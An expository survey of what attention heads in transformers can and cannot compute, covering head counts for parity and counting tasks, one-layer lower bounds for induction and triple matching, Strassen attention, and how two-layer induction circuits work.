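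The team tested each head in two ways. First, they set the output of all the other heads to zero and measured the accuracy of the model's own readout. All but one head scored 50%. Second, they fitted a new linear readout to the head's output. About half of the heads scored above 98% on this test, and about 40% were close to chance. With a new readout, three or four heads were enough for near-perfect accuracy, but the model's own readout needed all 16.

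The heads score so badly alone because most strongly favour one answer. Suppose one head adds 3 + s to the lead of "4" over "5" and another adds −3 + s, where s lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when 1s are in the majority. The first head alone always gives "4" and the second always gives "5", so each is right about half the time. Together they add 2s, which always has the right sign. Zsámboki and colleagues trace these biases to the end token, since the same heads must also make the model stop after "4" or "5". They call the heads a pseudo-ensemble because the heads approximate the same count but the readout can't treat their outputs alike.

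A head's success depends on how it divides its attention among the digits. Successful heads gave roughly equal attention to each 0 and each 1, and less than a tenth as much to each 2. One failed head gave each 0 about 4,900 times as much attention as each 1, so its output barely changed. Changing only the attention weights in a trained model made all the heads nearly perfect, provided they ignored the 2s and gave each 0 between 0.1 and 10 times as much attention as each 1. What the heads wrote for each digit made little difference.

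In principle, though, most of the failed heads still contain the answer. If the values of the three digits don't lie on one line, some linear readout scores a 0 as −1/r₀, a 1 as 1/r₁ and a 2 as zero, where r₀ and r₁ are the raw weights of 0 and 1. Ignoring the start token and "=", the result is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, divided by the total raw weight. Its sign is always right, but when attention is very uneven, it is tiny or changes very little compared with the readout's other terms. The team's second test therefore measures whether a fitting procedure finds the boundary, and the procedure can fail even where a boundary exists.

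The gap between what a model can represent and what it learns is clearest in the smallest models. The team built a correct solution by hand with one head and a single dimension throughout. In 650 attempts, training at that size never produced a perfect head, and only 0.6% of the heads exceeded 98%. With 32-dimensional embeddings and a head that was still one-dimensional, 17 of 100 attempts were perfect and 74 exceeded 98%. The solution doesn't need the extra dimensions, but they make it much easier for training to find. Training extra heads together didn't help in the same way. With two-dimensional embeddings, 1.7% of the heads trained alone were perfect, compared with 0.2% of those trained in groups of 64.

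### Majority and the effect of tied examples

In informal experiments with majority, which is the same comparison without the 2s, training produced a different solution from the usual hand-built one. The model has one head and one dimension. The head produces an output at every position, and a linear classifier takes the average of these outputs as input. In the hand-built version, all attention scores are zero, so the average is the fraction of 1s, and the classifier compares it with one half.

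In all ten training runs, the attention score was about 0.55 between bits with the same value and about −0.55 between bits with different values, so none of the runs ended with equal attention. Each bit gave about three times as much attention to a bit with its own value as to one with the other value. If 6 of 11 bits are 1, equal attention gives an average of 0.545, and this pattern gives 0.557. The trained head therefore slightly exaggerates the majority, and the classifier can still use a threshold of one half. The models were trained only on 11-bit strings but classified every 301-bit test string correctly.

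These runs used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the same model performed at chance, and a model with 1,024 dimensions levelled off at about 95%.

The training data mattered even more. A string of even length can contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and the experiments labelled such ties 0. Separate runs varied only the data:

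| Training strings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Odd length | 95.5% |
| Even length, about 22% ties | 70.9% |
| Even length, no ties | 95.8% |
| Even length, no ties, one answer more common | 95.8% |
| Even length, 30% ties, both answers equally common | 54.5% |

The ties were responsible, and neither the even length nor the imbalance between answers had any effect. According to the write-up, tied strings don't push the weights towards the clustered pattern, and no such pattern fits their label. The second claim is doubtful, because a threshold slightly above one half gives the right label to every string of a fixed length, including ties.

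That shifted threshold suggests another explanation if the test strings were longer than the training strings. The model may have learned the training task correctly, but with a threshold that fails on longer strings. At length 12, the threshold has to lie between 6/12 and 7/12. A threshold halfway between the two would misclassify about 43% of random 301-bit strings, because most majorities in long strings are narrow.

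### Parity in a model trained to add

In the counting model, training spread a computation over many heads, although one head could have done it. The modular-addition model that prompted Viswanathan and colleagues' question seems to be the opposite case, because parity was hard to read from any single head but not from all the heads together.

This model has four attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer, and it computes the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed number. The theorem that one head can't compute XOR can still apply to its heads, because the feed-forward layer comes after them and can't change their outputs. Earlier work explained much of the model in terms of sines and cosines of the inputs, which the feed-forward layer combines, but Zsámboki and colleagues point out that it didn't examine how the heads work together.

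The theorem also gives a rough limit on how accurately a linear readout of a single head can predict the parity of a sum. The ordinary sum of two numbers is odd if exactly one of them is odd, so its parity is an XOR. For any choice of one even and one odd number at each position, the readout gets the parity right for at most three of the four possible sums. Averaged over all such choices, its accuracy can't exceed about 75%. If single heads do much worse than that, the theorem explains only part of the gap between their accuracy and 100%.

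The theorem also doesn't imply that all four heads must take part. Two are enough for an XOR if the embeddings mark which numbers are odd. For such cases, Viswanathan and colleagues present their head counts as a reference point, giving the smallest number of heads that could compute the function to compare with the number a trained model uses.

### What is proved about learning AND, OR and parity

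The experiments so far show what training found in particular runs, but a few theorems are about training itself. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) studies a single softmax head that has to learn the AND or OR of an unknown subset of its input bits. It proves that one step of gradient descent is enough to direct the head's attention to the right bits if the training loss includes a teacher-forcing signal, a form of extra supervision.

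Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, study the parity of k relevant bits among n, where the model has to learn which bits are relevant. The model reads from a fixed classification token, averages its heads' outputs and passes the result to a small feed-forward network. One theorem shows that if only the feed-forward network is trained, then for any fixed choice of heads, some set of relevant bits keeps the model close to chance unless the square of the number of heads times the size of the feed-forward network's weights grows in proportion to n.

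The proof shows that with few heads and many positions, at least one position gets very little attention from every head on almost all inputs. If the bit there is relevant, flipping it reverses the correct answer but hardly changes what the heads pass to the network. With four fixed heads and 10,000 bits, for example, the bound allows perfect performance only if the product of the norms of the network's two weight layers is at least about 125.

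A second theorem covers the case where only the attention is trained and the network is fixed. The positions lie on a circle, and each head has a direction that determines which bit it reads. The softmax is so sharp that each head reads essentially one bit. The network has k units whose weights already compute the parity of the k relevant bits from their average, so training only has to point the k heads at those bits. According to the theorem, gradient descent from random initial directions multiplies the loss by at most a constant c < 1 at every step.

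Training teaches the heads only where to attend, since the network computes parity from the start. With a linear readout, the heads would have to compute the parity themselves, and Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this takes k heads. The efficiency in the paper's title refers to the number of parameters, which depends on k and not on n. The guaranteed number of training steps, however, grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ, because the gap between c and 1 in the proof contains a factor of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For 20 bits, this factor alone is about one in two million. Each step also uses all 2ⁿ possible inputs.

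The guarantee can't hold for every starting point either. Suppose k = 2 and both heads start in the same direction. They receive the same updates and stay identical. If the two relevant bits aren't neighbours on the circle, no single direction divides the attention equally between them while ignoring the rest, so the loss can't reach zero. The proof relies on an inequality under which the gradient is never small while the loss is large. As stated, that inequality covers this case too, so it needs a further condition on the weights. Random directions almost never coincide exactly, but excluding identical starts doesn't by itself prove that two heads can't later settle on the same bit.

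## One layer on long inputs

The exact head counts for parity and similar functions assume that vectors can be as wide and numbers as precise as necessary. In a real layer, the number of heads, the width and the numerical precision are fixed, but the input may be thousands of tokens long. One layer fails at some tasks on long inputs because the heads' output can't hold enough information about the input.

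### The induction task

The induction heads mentioned in the first section perform the best-known task of this kind. For each token in a sequence, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the same token and output the token that followed it. If there is none, it outputs a special symbol. At the end of "a c b a d b a", the correct output is d, because d followed the previous a.

A head at the final a can easily attend to the previous a, since its query can match that token's key. But the value it reads is computed from that a and contains nothing about the next token. The d has the right value, but its embedding doesn't show that it comes after an a.

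In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that for any one-layer transformer that solves the task, the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. This holds even for a vocabulary of three symbols, and for any positional embeddings. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

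### Why the heads can't carry enough information

The proof comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. In a problem called INDEX, Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then state her i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so her message needs at least k bits. If it were shorter, two of her 2^k possible strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them whenever i is a position where they differ.

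Alice and Bob can turn INDEX into an induction task by building a sequence of k pairs followed by "?". Alice supplies the second token of each pair, which is one of her bits. Bob supplies the first, which is "?" in pair i and 0 in every other pair. If Alice's bits are 1 0 0 1 and i is 3, the pairs are

(0 1) (0 0) (? 0) (0 1) ?

The brackets only mark the pairs. The previous "?" comes just before Alice's third bit, so the correct output at the end is the bit Bob needs.

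Now suppose Alice and Bob both have a copy of a one-layer model that solves the induction task. The query at the final "?" is always the same, so Alice can compute the raw weights of her own tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends Bob the total of these weights and the weighted average of her tokens' values. If her tokens have a total weight of 3 and an average value of 0.2, and Bob's have a total weight of 1 and an average value of 1, the head outputs (3 · 0.2 + 1 · 1)/4 = 0.4. Bob can then run the rest of the model and read off the answer.

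For each head, the message contains one number per dimension and one more for the total weight, each with a few times the model's precision. Its length is therefore proportional to heads times width times precision. Since the message must be at least k bits long and the sequence has 2k + 1 tokens, this product must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length.

For models of ordinary size, the proof applies only to long inputs. If a layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions and uses 16-bit numbers, and each number in the message takes three times that precision, the message has about 37,000 bits. The proof then excludes a perfect one-layer solution only for inputs of more than about 74,000 tokens. On shorter inputs, a one-layer model may still fail for other reasons. Sanford and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on an induction task that two-layer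 models could learn.

Similar arguments cover other lookup tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies the INDEX argument to a graph listed edge by edge, where the model must name the one vertex that a given vertex points to. The product of heads, width and precision must then grow in proportion to the number of edges. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports a comparable limit for checking whether brackets are correctly nested.

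### Matching pairs and triples

An induction step involves three tokens: the current one, its earlier occurrence and the token that followed that occurrence. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, had already found a sharp difference between relations of two tokens and relations of three.

In pair matching, the input is a list of N numbers. For each number x, the model has to decide whether the list contains a y such that x + y is a multiple of some fixed M. If M is 10, for example, a 3 matches a 7. In triple matching, the model looks instead for a y and a z in the list such that x + y + z is a multiple of M.

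One head with three dimensions solves pair matching for lists of any length. Imagine a clock face with M hours, so that each number corresponds to an angle. If the embedding of a number contains the cosine and sine of its angle, suitable queries and keys give y the score

c · cos(2π(x + y)/M)

This score reaches its maximum, c, only when x + y is a multiple of M. The model also has a blank token, which always scores c. Every number has the value 1 and the blank has the value 0, so the head outputs the share of attention that goes to numbers. For x = 3, M = 10 and c = 20, two lists give these results:

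| List | Scores of the four numbers | Score of the blank | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 8 5 7 | −16.2, 16.2, 6.2, 20 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 3 8 5 6 | −16.2, 16.2, 6.2, 16.2 | 20 | 0.04 |

The 7 in the first list gets as much attention as the blank, while in the second list nearly all the attention goes to the blank. With larger M and longer lists, c has to increase. A threshold between 1/6 and 1/3 then separates the two cases, and the head still needs only three dimensions and a number of bits proportional to log M.

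For triple matching, the same paper proves that the product of heads, width and precision in one layer must be at least on the order of N/log log N. The proof considers only the answer at the first number, which is always 0, and we can require the three numbers to come from different positions. The question is then whether any two of the other numbers add up to a multiple of M. Alice writes half of these numbers and Bob the other half. If each has three bits, Alice writes 2, 3 and 4, but replaces a number with 1 wherever her bit is 0. Bob does the same with −2, −3 and −4. If Alice's bits are 1 0 1 and Bob's are 0 1 1, the list is

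0, 2, 1, 4, 1, −3, −4

For a large enough M, the only match is between 4 and −4, and it exists because both people have a 1 in the third position. Finding out whether two people have a 1 in the same position is called set disjointness, and it requires them to exchange as many bits as each of them holds. If the layer were small, they could again find the answer with a shorter exchange by simulating the heads, so the layer can't be small.

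The query explains the difference between pairs and triples. A small layer can test whether the current token has a partner, because the query contains that token, but it can't test whether two other tokens are partners of each other. The same obstacle prevents one head from computing XOR at a fixed query, but on long inputs adding a few heads doesn't remove it.

Sanford and colleagues proved the bound for one layer. They also conjecture that triple matching remains hard for several layers, so that the number of heads, width, depth or precision would have to grow as some power of N. Their proof doesn't extend to several layers because a two-layer model can easily handle the special lists used in it. The first layer looks for a partner for each number in one half of the list, and the second checks whether any search succeeded.

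They support the conjecture with an informal estimate. They assume that each head can bring to a position information about at most width times precision further tokens. If a list of random numbers contains one matching triple, a position is unlikely to receive two members of the triple unless the product of the number of heads, the width, the precision and the number of layers reaches about √N. The estimate also assumes that which tokens a position receives doesn't depend on where the triple is. A proof would have to show that no choice of weights does better.

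The team doubts that language modelling often requires such searches. The subject, verb and object of a sentence are usually close together, and a model can combine two of them before adding the third. The paper illustrates this with two easier versions of triple matching. If y and z must be next to each other, two layers with three dimensions are enough. If all three numbers must lie within K positions of one another, one layer with a width proportional to K log N is enough. Its head copies the whole neighbourhood into one vector, and a feed-forward layer then checks every triple.

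### Averaging a chosen set of tokens

Copying a neighbourhood is a special case of a task that the same paper calls sparse averaging. Each token contains a data vector and a list of q positions. At each token, the model has to output the average of the data vectors at the listed positions.

The scores are harder to construct than the values, since each token can just write its data into its value. To put an attention weight of 1/q on each listed position, the query must give those q keys the same high score and every other key a lower one, and this must be possible for any choice of q positions.

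Four keys at the corners of a square show why this requires width. A query can score two neighbouring corners above the other two, but it can't do this for two opposite corners. Both pairs of opposite corners have the same midpoint, so their scores have the same sum, and the keys in one pair can't both score higher than the keys in the other. In three dimensions, the keys can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query can score any two of them above the other two.

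In general, one head can approximate the average as closely as desired if its width is at least on the order of q log N plus the dimension of the data. With unlimited precision, the factor log N disappears. A head that is much narrower can't work, because width times precision must be at least proportional to q. To prove this, Sanford and colleagues let Alice write the list of positions and Bob the data. The tokens come in q pairs, and Alice lists one token from each pair:

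| | First token of a pair | Second token of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lists it if her bit is | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's data there | 1 if his bit is 1, otherwise −1 | always −1 |

The average is exactly −1 if Alice's and Bob's strings have no 1 in the same place, and at least −1 + 2/q if they do. Alice only has to send Bob her query, which has width times precision bits, and Bob can compute the rest. If the head is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases, this solves set disjointness, so the query needs at least about q bits.

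The width therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the head must average and hardly at all on input length. By contrast, a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every input position, needs a first layer whose width grows in proportion to N times the data dimension. A recurrent network, which reads the tokens one at a time, needs at least about N bits of memory. In a small experiment with 20 tokens and q = 3, a trained head developed an attention pattern much like the one in the construction.

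### Composing two functions

Answering "Who is the mother of Ann's teacher?" requires two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first. In the mathematical version, the input lists the values of a function g, then the values of a function h, and then a number x. The model has to output h(g(x)) at x. If g has the values 3, 1, 2 and h has the values 2, 3, 1, then for x = 1 the model must find g(1) = 3 and then h(3) = 1. A head at x can find the right entry in the first list, but its query doesn't contain g(1), so it can't find the right entry in the second.

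Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou introduced this task in 2024 and analysed it with a communication argument. According to *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025), they showed that if a one-layer transformer's precision grows more slowly than the input size n, its width must grow as some power of n to perform the task.

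Every communication argument needs such a limit on precision because it counts bits. If numbers could have unlimited digits, Alice could send Bob her whole string as one number. It was therefore unclear whether one layer fails because of how attention works or only because its numbers have limited precision.

### Limits that remain with infinite precision

Kozachinskiy (2024) settled this for composition in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*. He used a version with a single function φ, whose values are the n input tokens, and asked whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. Suppose the first token is a number a from 2 to n and every other token is 1 or 2. Then φ(1) = a, so φ(φ(1)) = 1 exactly when the token at position a is 1. This is INDEX again, with the first token as the index.

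Separating the first token from the others, we can write the head's output as

(u + v) / (r + s)

where u and r come from the first token, and v and s from all the others. If the width is d, then v and s together consist of d + 1 numbers. Think of the model as a device with d + 1 dials, which the other tokens set, and with the first token as its input. There are n − 1 possible first tokens. If the model is correct, some setting of the dials must produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers to them, since each answer depends on a different token.

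A model's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which it can produce every pattern of yes/no answers as its parameters vary. A theorem from 1995 shows that the VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic steps and comparisons needed to compute the answer. If the width and the feed-forward layer are both too small, the VC dimension is below n − 1 and the model must make a mistake. The bound doesn't depend on how many digits each number has, so extra precision doesn't help.

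Kozachinskiy and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to any number of heads and any yes-or-no function. They divide the input positions into two groups, treat one group as parameters and the other as inputs, and choose the division that gives the largest VC dimension. For one layer to compute the function, its width, its number of heads or the size of its feed-forward layer must be at least some fixed power of that dimension. The method also gives limits for triple matching, where they exclude 0 from the input because 0 + 0 + 0 would always count as a match.

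They also apply it to the composition of two relations, such as whether two researchers have a co-author in common. Each pair of researchers has its own token, stating whether they have written a paper together. Many different researchers could be the shared co-author, whereas a function gives only one value for each input. Two layers can compose functions, but the team sees no obvious way to compose relations with any fixed number of layers.

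These results are less specific about size than the communication bounds. They show that something must grow as a power of n but don't specify the power, so they don't give a minimum size for inputs of any particular length.

Precision does make a difference for some tasks. To check whether a string of bits reads the same backwards, a head can compute a number proportional to

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + …

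where a₁ and b₁ are the first and last bits, a₂ and b₂ the second and the second to last, and so on. The number is 0 only if every pair agrees, which a small feed-forward layer can check. This takes about as many binary digits as there are bits. If the precision grows more slowly than every power of n, a communication argument shows that the width must grow as a power of n. With one head and a linear readout, even unlimited precision isn't enough, because for two bits the task is to decide whether they are equal.

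Kozachinskiy attributes the difference from composition to the VC dimension. Once the second half of the string is fixed, only one first half gives the answer yes. A VC dimension of 2 would require some second half to give yes for two different first halves, so the VC dimension is only 1.

### With a feed-forward layer after the heads

Most of these bounds hold even if the readout is nonlinear. In the communication proofs, Bob can apply any function to the heads' output without more information from Alice, so the bounds for induction, triple matching and sparse averaging still hold if a feed-forward layer of any size follows the heads.

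The bounds for infinite precision hold only if that layer is small. This restriction is unavoidable, because a head with infinite precision can write the whole input into one number, and a large enough network can compute any function of the input from that number.

Neither method is useful for parity. Alice can send Bob the parity of her half of the input, which is a single bit. The VC dimension is also 1, because the other half matters only through whether it has an even or odd number of ones. The proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that one layer can't compute parity at every length uses average sensitivity instead. This is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is n for parity of n bits, but grows more slowly than n for a one-layer transformer.

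| Task | What must grow with the input | Feed-forward layer after the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, triple matching | heads × width × precision | any size |
| Composition with infinite precision | heads, width or feed-forward size | included in the bound |
| Parity, bound by Hsu | heads × degree of the readout | must be a ratio of polynomials of limited degree |
| Parity, exact count by Rajaraman and colleagues | heads | none |

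Parity is thus hard for a layer with few heads and a simple readout, even though very little information has to pass between parts of the input. Induction is hard because more information has to pass between those parts than the heads can carry, and no readout can recover the missing information.

### When one small layer can look up a function

Looking up a value in a list isn't always hard for one layer. Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, studied inputs that list the values of a function f and end with a target number i, for which the model must output f(i). Rajaraman and colleagues contrast this setup with their construction for arbitrary functions, where the weights contain the function and the input contains only the bits to which it applies.

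Whether a small layer can do the task depends on the layout of the list. Suppose that f(0) = 2, f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 1, and that the target is 2, so the answer is 1. A key here means a number to which the function applies. Pairs in brackets are single tokens:

| Layout | Input | Can one small layer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Values only, in order of their keys | 2, 0, 1, then 2 | yes |
| Key and value in one token, keys in order | (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1), then 2 | yes |
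| Key and value in one token, keys in any order | (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2), then 2 | yes |
| Key and value in neighbouring tokens, keys in order | 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, then 2 | yes |
| Key and value in neighbouring tokens, keys in any order | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, then 2 | no |

In each of the first four layouts, one head with four dimensions and about log n bits of precision is enough. Each number becomes a point on a circle, and the query is the point for the target. If key and value share a token, the head compares the query with the key and copies the value. If the keys are in order, the position determines which key a value belongs to, so the head can compare the query with the positional embedding and ignore any keys in the list. These constructions use hard attention, where the head reads only the highest-scoring token. Strobl and colleagues think softmax heads can probably simulate them.

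In the last layout, neither the content nor the position of the token with the value gives any information about its key. Finding the value is then much like an induction step, and the same communication argument applies. Alice holds n values, each of which can be any of n numbers, so her message needs n log₂ n bits. The product of the number of heads, the width and the precision must therefore be at least a third of n log₂ n.

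A softmax layer can meet this bound up to a constant factor. Its single head has 2n + 2 dimensions and copies the input into one vector, and a large feed-forward layer computes the answer from it. With hard attention, no single layer of any size can compute the answer once n is at least 4. Two layers need only seven dimensions to compute it.

A layer below the bound must also have some minimum error rate. If the function is random, n is large enough, and three times the product of heads, width and precision is half of n log₂ n, the model is wrong at least one time in six. This method never guarantees an error rate above one in three, even for a far smaller layer.

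The team also trained models with one head. In the four easy layouts, with functions of 100 numbers and at least eight dimensions for each number, the best of five runs always exceeded 99.8% accuracy. Models without positional embeddings did no better than chance in the two layouts that require them in theory. But many other runs failed. When each token contained a key and a value, with the keys in any order and eight dimensions for each number, the five runs averaged only 25% accuracy. Two dimensions for each number are enough in theory, but no trained model came close to perfect accuracy with so few.

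In the hard layout, one-layer models learned functions of 10 numbers almost perfectly. For 20 numbers and 32 dimensions, the best one-layer run reached 70%, while the best two-layer run reached 100%. This gap fits the theory, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because for 20 numbers the product of heads, width and precision only has to be about 29, and one head with 32 dimensions and 32-bit numbers has a product of 1,024. Strobl and colleagues suggest that the one-layer models may have failed partly because the known solution needs a much larger feed-forward layer than these models had.

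### Scoring three tokens at once

Changing attention itself can also overcome these limits. An ordinary head gives a score to each source token, whereas third-order attention, which Sanford and colleagues defined in 2023, gives a score to each pair of source tokens. A single third-order head with five dimensions can solve triple matching. It uses the same clock face as before, with a score of c · cos(2π(x + y + z)/M). The drawback is that n tokens require n³ scores instead of n². For 1,000 tokens, that is a billion scores instead of a million.

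Strassen attention, the mechanism proposed by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, also considers triples but builds each score from three ordinary dot products. Each token has three vectors, f, g and h, which it uses according to its role in the triple. For destination i and sources j and k, the score is

s(i, j, k) = (f_i · g_j + g_j · h_k + h_k · f_i) / √d

A softmax over all pairs of sources turns these scores into weights a(i, j, k). Each source also has two value vectors, v and w, and the head writes

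output(i) = Σ a(i, j, k) · (v_j ⊙ w_k)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Three dot products are enough for function composition because each of its two lookups compares only two tokens. Let j be a position in the list for g and k a position in the list for h. The score can be a large constant times

−(x − j)² − (g(j) − k)²

which is highest when j = x and k = g(x). In the earlier example, where x is 1, the head reads the first entry of g, which is 3, and the third entry of h. If one coordinate of v is always 1 and the same coordinate of w contains the value of h, their product is the answer.

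Triple matching works similarly. The score −(x + y + z − M)² depends on three numbers, but it expands into terms that each involve at most two. One head searches for triples that add up to M and a second for triples that add up to 2M, the only possible multiples of M when each number lies between 1 and M − 1. A small feed-forward layer then checks whether the best triple has the right sum. One layer of constant size can also compose relations.

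The form of the score also reduces the resources the head needs. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the raw weight of a triple is X_ij · Y_jk · Z_ki, where each factor depends on only two tokens. The softmax denominator for destination i is the sum of these products over all j and k, which is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix product XYZ. The numerator requires a similar product for each dimension of the values. The head's output can therefore be computed without listing the triples, using memory proportional to n², as for a table of ordinary attention scores.

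The running time of Strassen attention is d times that of multiplying two n × n matrices. The usual method for multiplying them takes n³ steps, and the best known bound is about n^2.372. Third-order attention can't be sped up this way, because its score multiplies coordinates of all three vectors together. Strassen attention is still slower than ordinary attention, whose running time grows with n².

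An older mechanism, triangular attention, composes relations by giving each pair of items its own token and attending over the items that could link them. It is fast if the input already has this form, but for an ordinary sequence the model must first create n² tokens, and the running time grows as n³. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also found a task that is hard for triangular attention. Two researchers now count as linked if a co-author of one is at the same university as a co-author of the other, and these co-authors are different people. One layer with Strassen attention can solve this at constant size, but a layer that combines ordinary and triangular heads needs a size that grows as a power of n.

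In the team's experiments, models with Strassen attention learned all four tasks. They were significantly more accurate than models with ordinary attention and trained faster than models with the other three-way mechanisms.

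## Several layers: heads that use the output of earlier heads

A small single layer fails at induction on long inputs because the token it should copy contains no trace of the token before it. A second layer removes this obstacle. By the time its heads read a position, the first layer has already written information from other positions there. Elhage and colleagues speak of composition when a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, and they distinguish three kinds:

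- In value composition, the later head passes on what the earlier head wrote at the source.
- In key composition, the earlier head's output at the source changes the source's key, and so how much attention the source attracts.
- In query composition, the earlier head's output at the destination changes the query, and so which sources the later head favours.

A second layer helps with XOR. A head in the first layer can compute XOR at the second bit, where the query depends on that bit, and a head in the second layer can attend from the fixed "?" to that position and copy the result.

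The same idea extends to parity. For eight bits, the first layer computes the XOR of each neighbouring pair at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. The second layer combines these results at positions 4 and 8, the third combines those two at position 8, and the fourth copies the answer to the "?". Layers two and three use query and key composition, because their scores multiply results from the previous layer, and the last layer uses value composition. Four layers with one head each can therefore compute the function that a single layer needs eight heads to compute, if the attention is sharp enough to keep each layer's errors small.

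### The paths through two layers

Path expansion works for two layers as it did for one. Let g number the heads in the first layer and h those in the second. Without position and layer normalisation, the logits at position i are the sum of four parts:

1. the direct path, W_U W_E t(i)
2. the first-layer heads alone, Σ_g Σ_j a_g(i, j) · W_U W_OV,g W_E t(j)
3. the second-layer heads alone, Σ_h Σ_j a_h(i, j) · W_U W_OV,h W_E t(j)
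4. the pairs of heads, Σ_h Σ_g Σ_j a_hg(i, j) · W_U W_OV,h W_OV,g W_E t(j)

In the fourth part,

a_hg(i, j) = Σ_m a_h(i, m) · a_g(m, j)

where m runs over the positions at which information can stop on its way from j to i. This part is value composition. Each pair has attention weights that sum to 1 and an OV table of its own, so it behaves like one more head. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head reads the token two back. The team often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads may do that job. Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones.

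Query and key composition don't add paths to this list. They change the attention weights a_h themselves. Let x(i) now stand for the embedding at position i, and u(i) for everything the first layer wrote there. Before the division by √d_h, a second-layer head's score is

x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j) + u(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j) + x(i)ᵀ W_QK u(j) + u(i)ᵀ W_QK u(j)

A one-layer model has only the first term. The second term is query composition and the third is key composition. The fourth involves both, and it can compare two tokens, neither of which is at position i or j.

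If we freeze the attention weights, the logits are still a linear function of the tokens, however many virtual heads there are. So value composition can carry the result of an interaction to another position, but it can't create an interaction. Query and key composition can, and the proofs that limit a single layer with a fixed query don't apply to them, because a source's raw weight no longer depends on only one input bit.

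### Building an induction head

Suppose the text is "A B C A", preceded by a start token, and the model should continue with B. A first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token into coordinates that the embeddings don't use. The position of B then contains both "B" and "preceded by A".

At the final A, a second-layer head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the copied tokens. The key at B therefore matches, although B itself plays no part in the match. Let a match score 6, the start token 3 and everything else 0:

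| Position | Token | Previous token, as copied | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none | 3 | 4.7% |
| 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | B | A | 6 | 94.6% |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.2% |

The OV circuit copies the attended token. If full attention to B would add 10 to B's logit, the head adds about 9.5. When there is no match, as in "A B C D", the start token takes 83% of the attention. The head writes nothing when it reads the start token, so its output is small.

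Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, give explicit matrices for such a circuit. (This is a different team from the one that proved the exact head counts for parity.) After the first layer, each residual vector consists of two constants and three blocks with one entry per vocabulary token. The first block marks the current token, the second marks the previous token, and the third is reserved for the output. With the constants left out, the second layer uses

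W_Q = c · [I 0 0]

W_K = c · [0 I 0]

where I is the identity matrix. The product W_QᵀW_K links the destination's current-token block to the source's previous-token block, so the score is c² for a match and 0 otherwise. The value and output matrices copy the current-token block into the output block. A vocabulary of S tokens needs 3S + 2 dimensions, or 14 for four letters.

If A has occurred three times before, followed twice by B and once by C, all three matches have the same score. As c grows, the output approaches 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The circuit's output then approximates how often each token has followed the current one in this text.

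A second design shifts positions, using query composition instead of key composition. A first-layer head at the final A attends to the earlier A, which it can find by matching tokens, and copies that token's positional embedding (position 2 in the example). The second-layer head turns this into a query for position 3 and reads B there. If the positional embeddings are points on circles, moving one place forward is a fixed rotation, which W_Q can include. Elhage and colleagues point out that such an algorithm requires positional embeddings in the residual stream, so their own models couldn't use it, and neither can models with rotary embeddings.

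### The circuit in a trained model

Elhage and colleagues looked for composition in a trained two-layer model by comparing weight matrices. If a first-layer head writes in directions that a second-layer head's keys read from, the product of the second head's W_QK and the first head's W_OV is large. They measured the product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), divided it by the norms of the two factors, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. They did the same for queries and values.

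In the published results, several second-layer heads had strong key composition with a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. Most other heads seemed to take no part in composition and to work much like the heads of a one-layer model.

The team later found a bug in this calculation. Their software had moved a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other, which changes the Frobenius norm but not the eigenvalues. As a result, it had measured something close to the specific pattern of an induction head and filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected results, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the trained circuit is less minimal than the textbook version.

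Three further tests support the account. In one, the model read a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help with such a sequence, but the second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition. A one-layer copying head can't do this because it relies on learned statistics about which tokens can plausibly follow which.

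The second test used eigenvalues. An induction head should match a token with itself on the key side and copy on the value side, so both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This held for all the induction heads. The team had picked these heads for their strong key composition, but this didn't make the test circular, because a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

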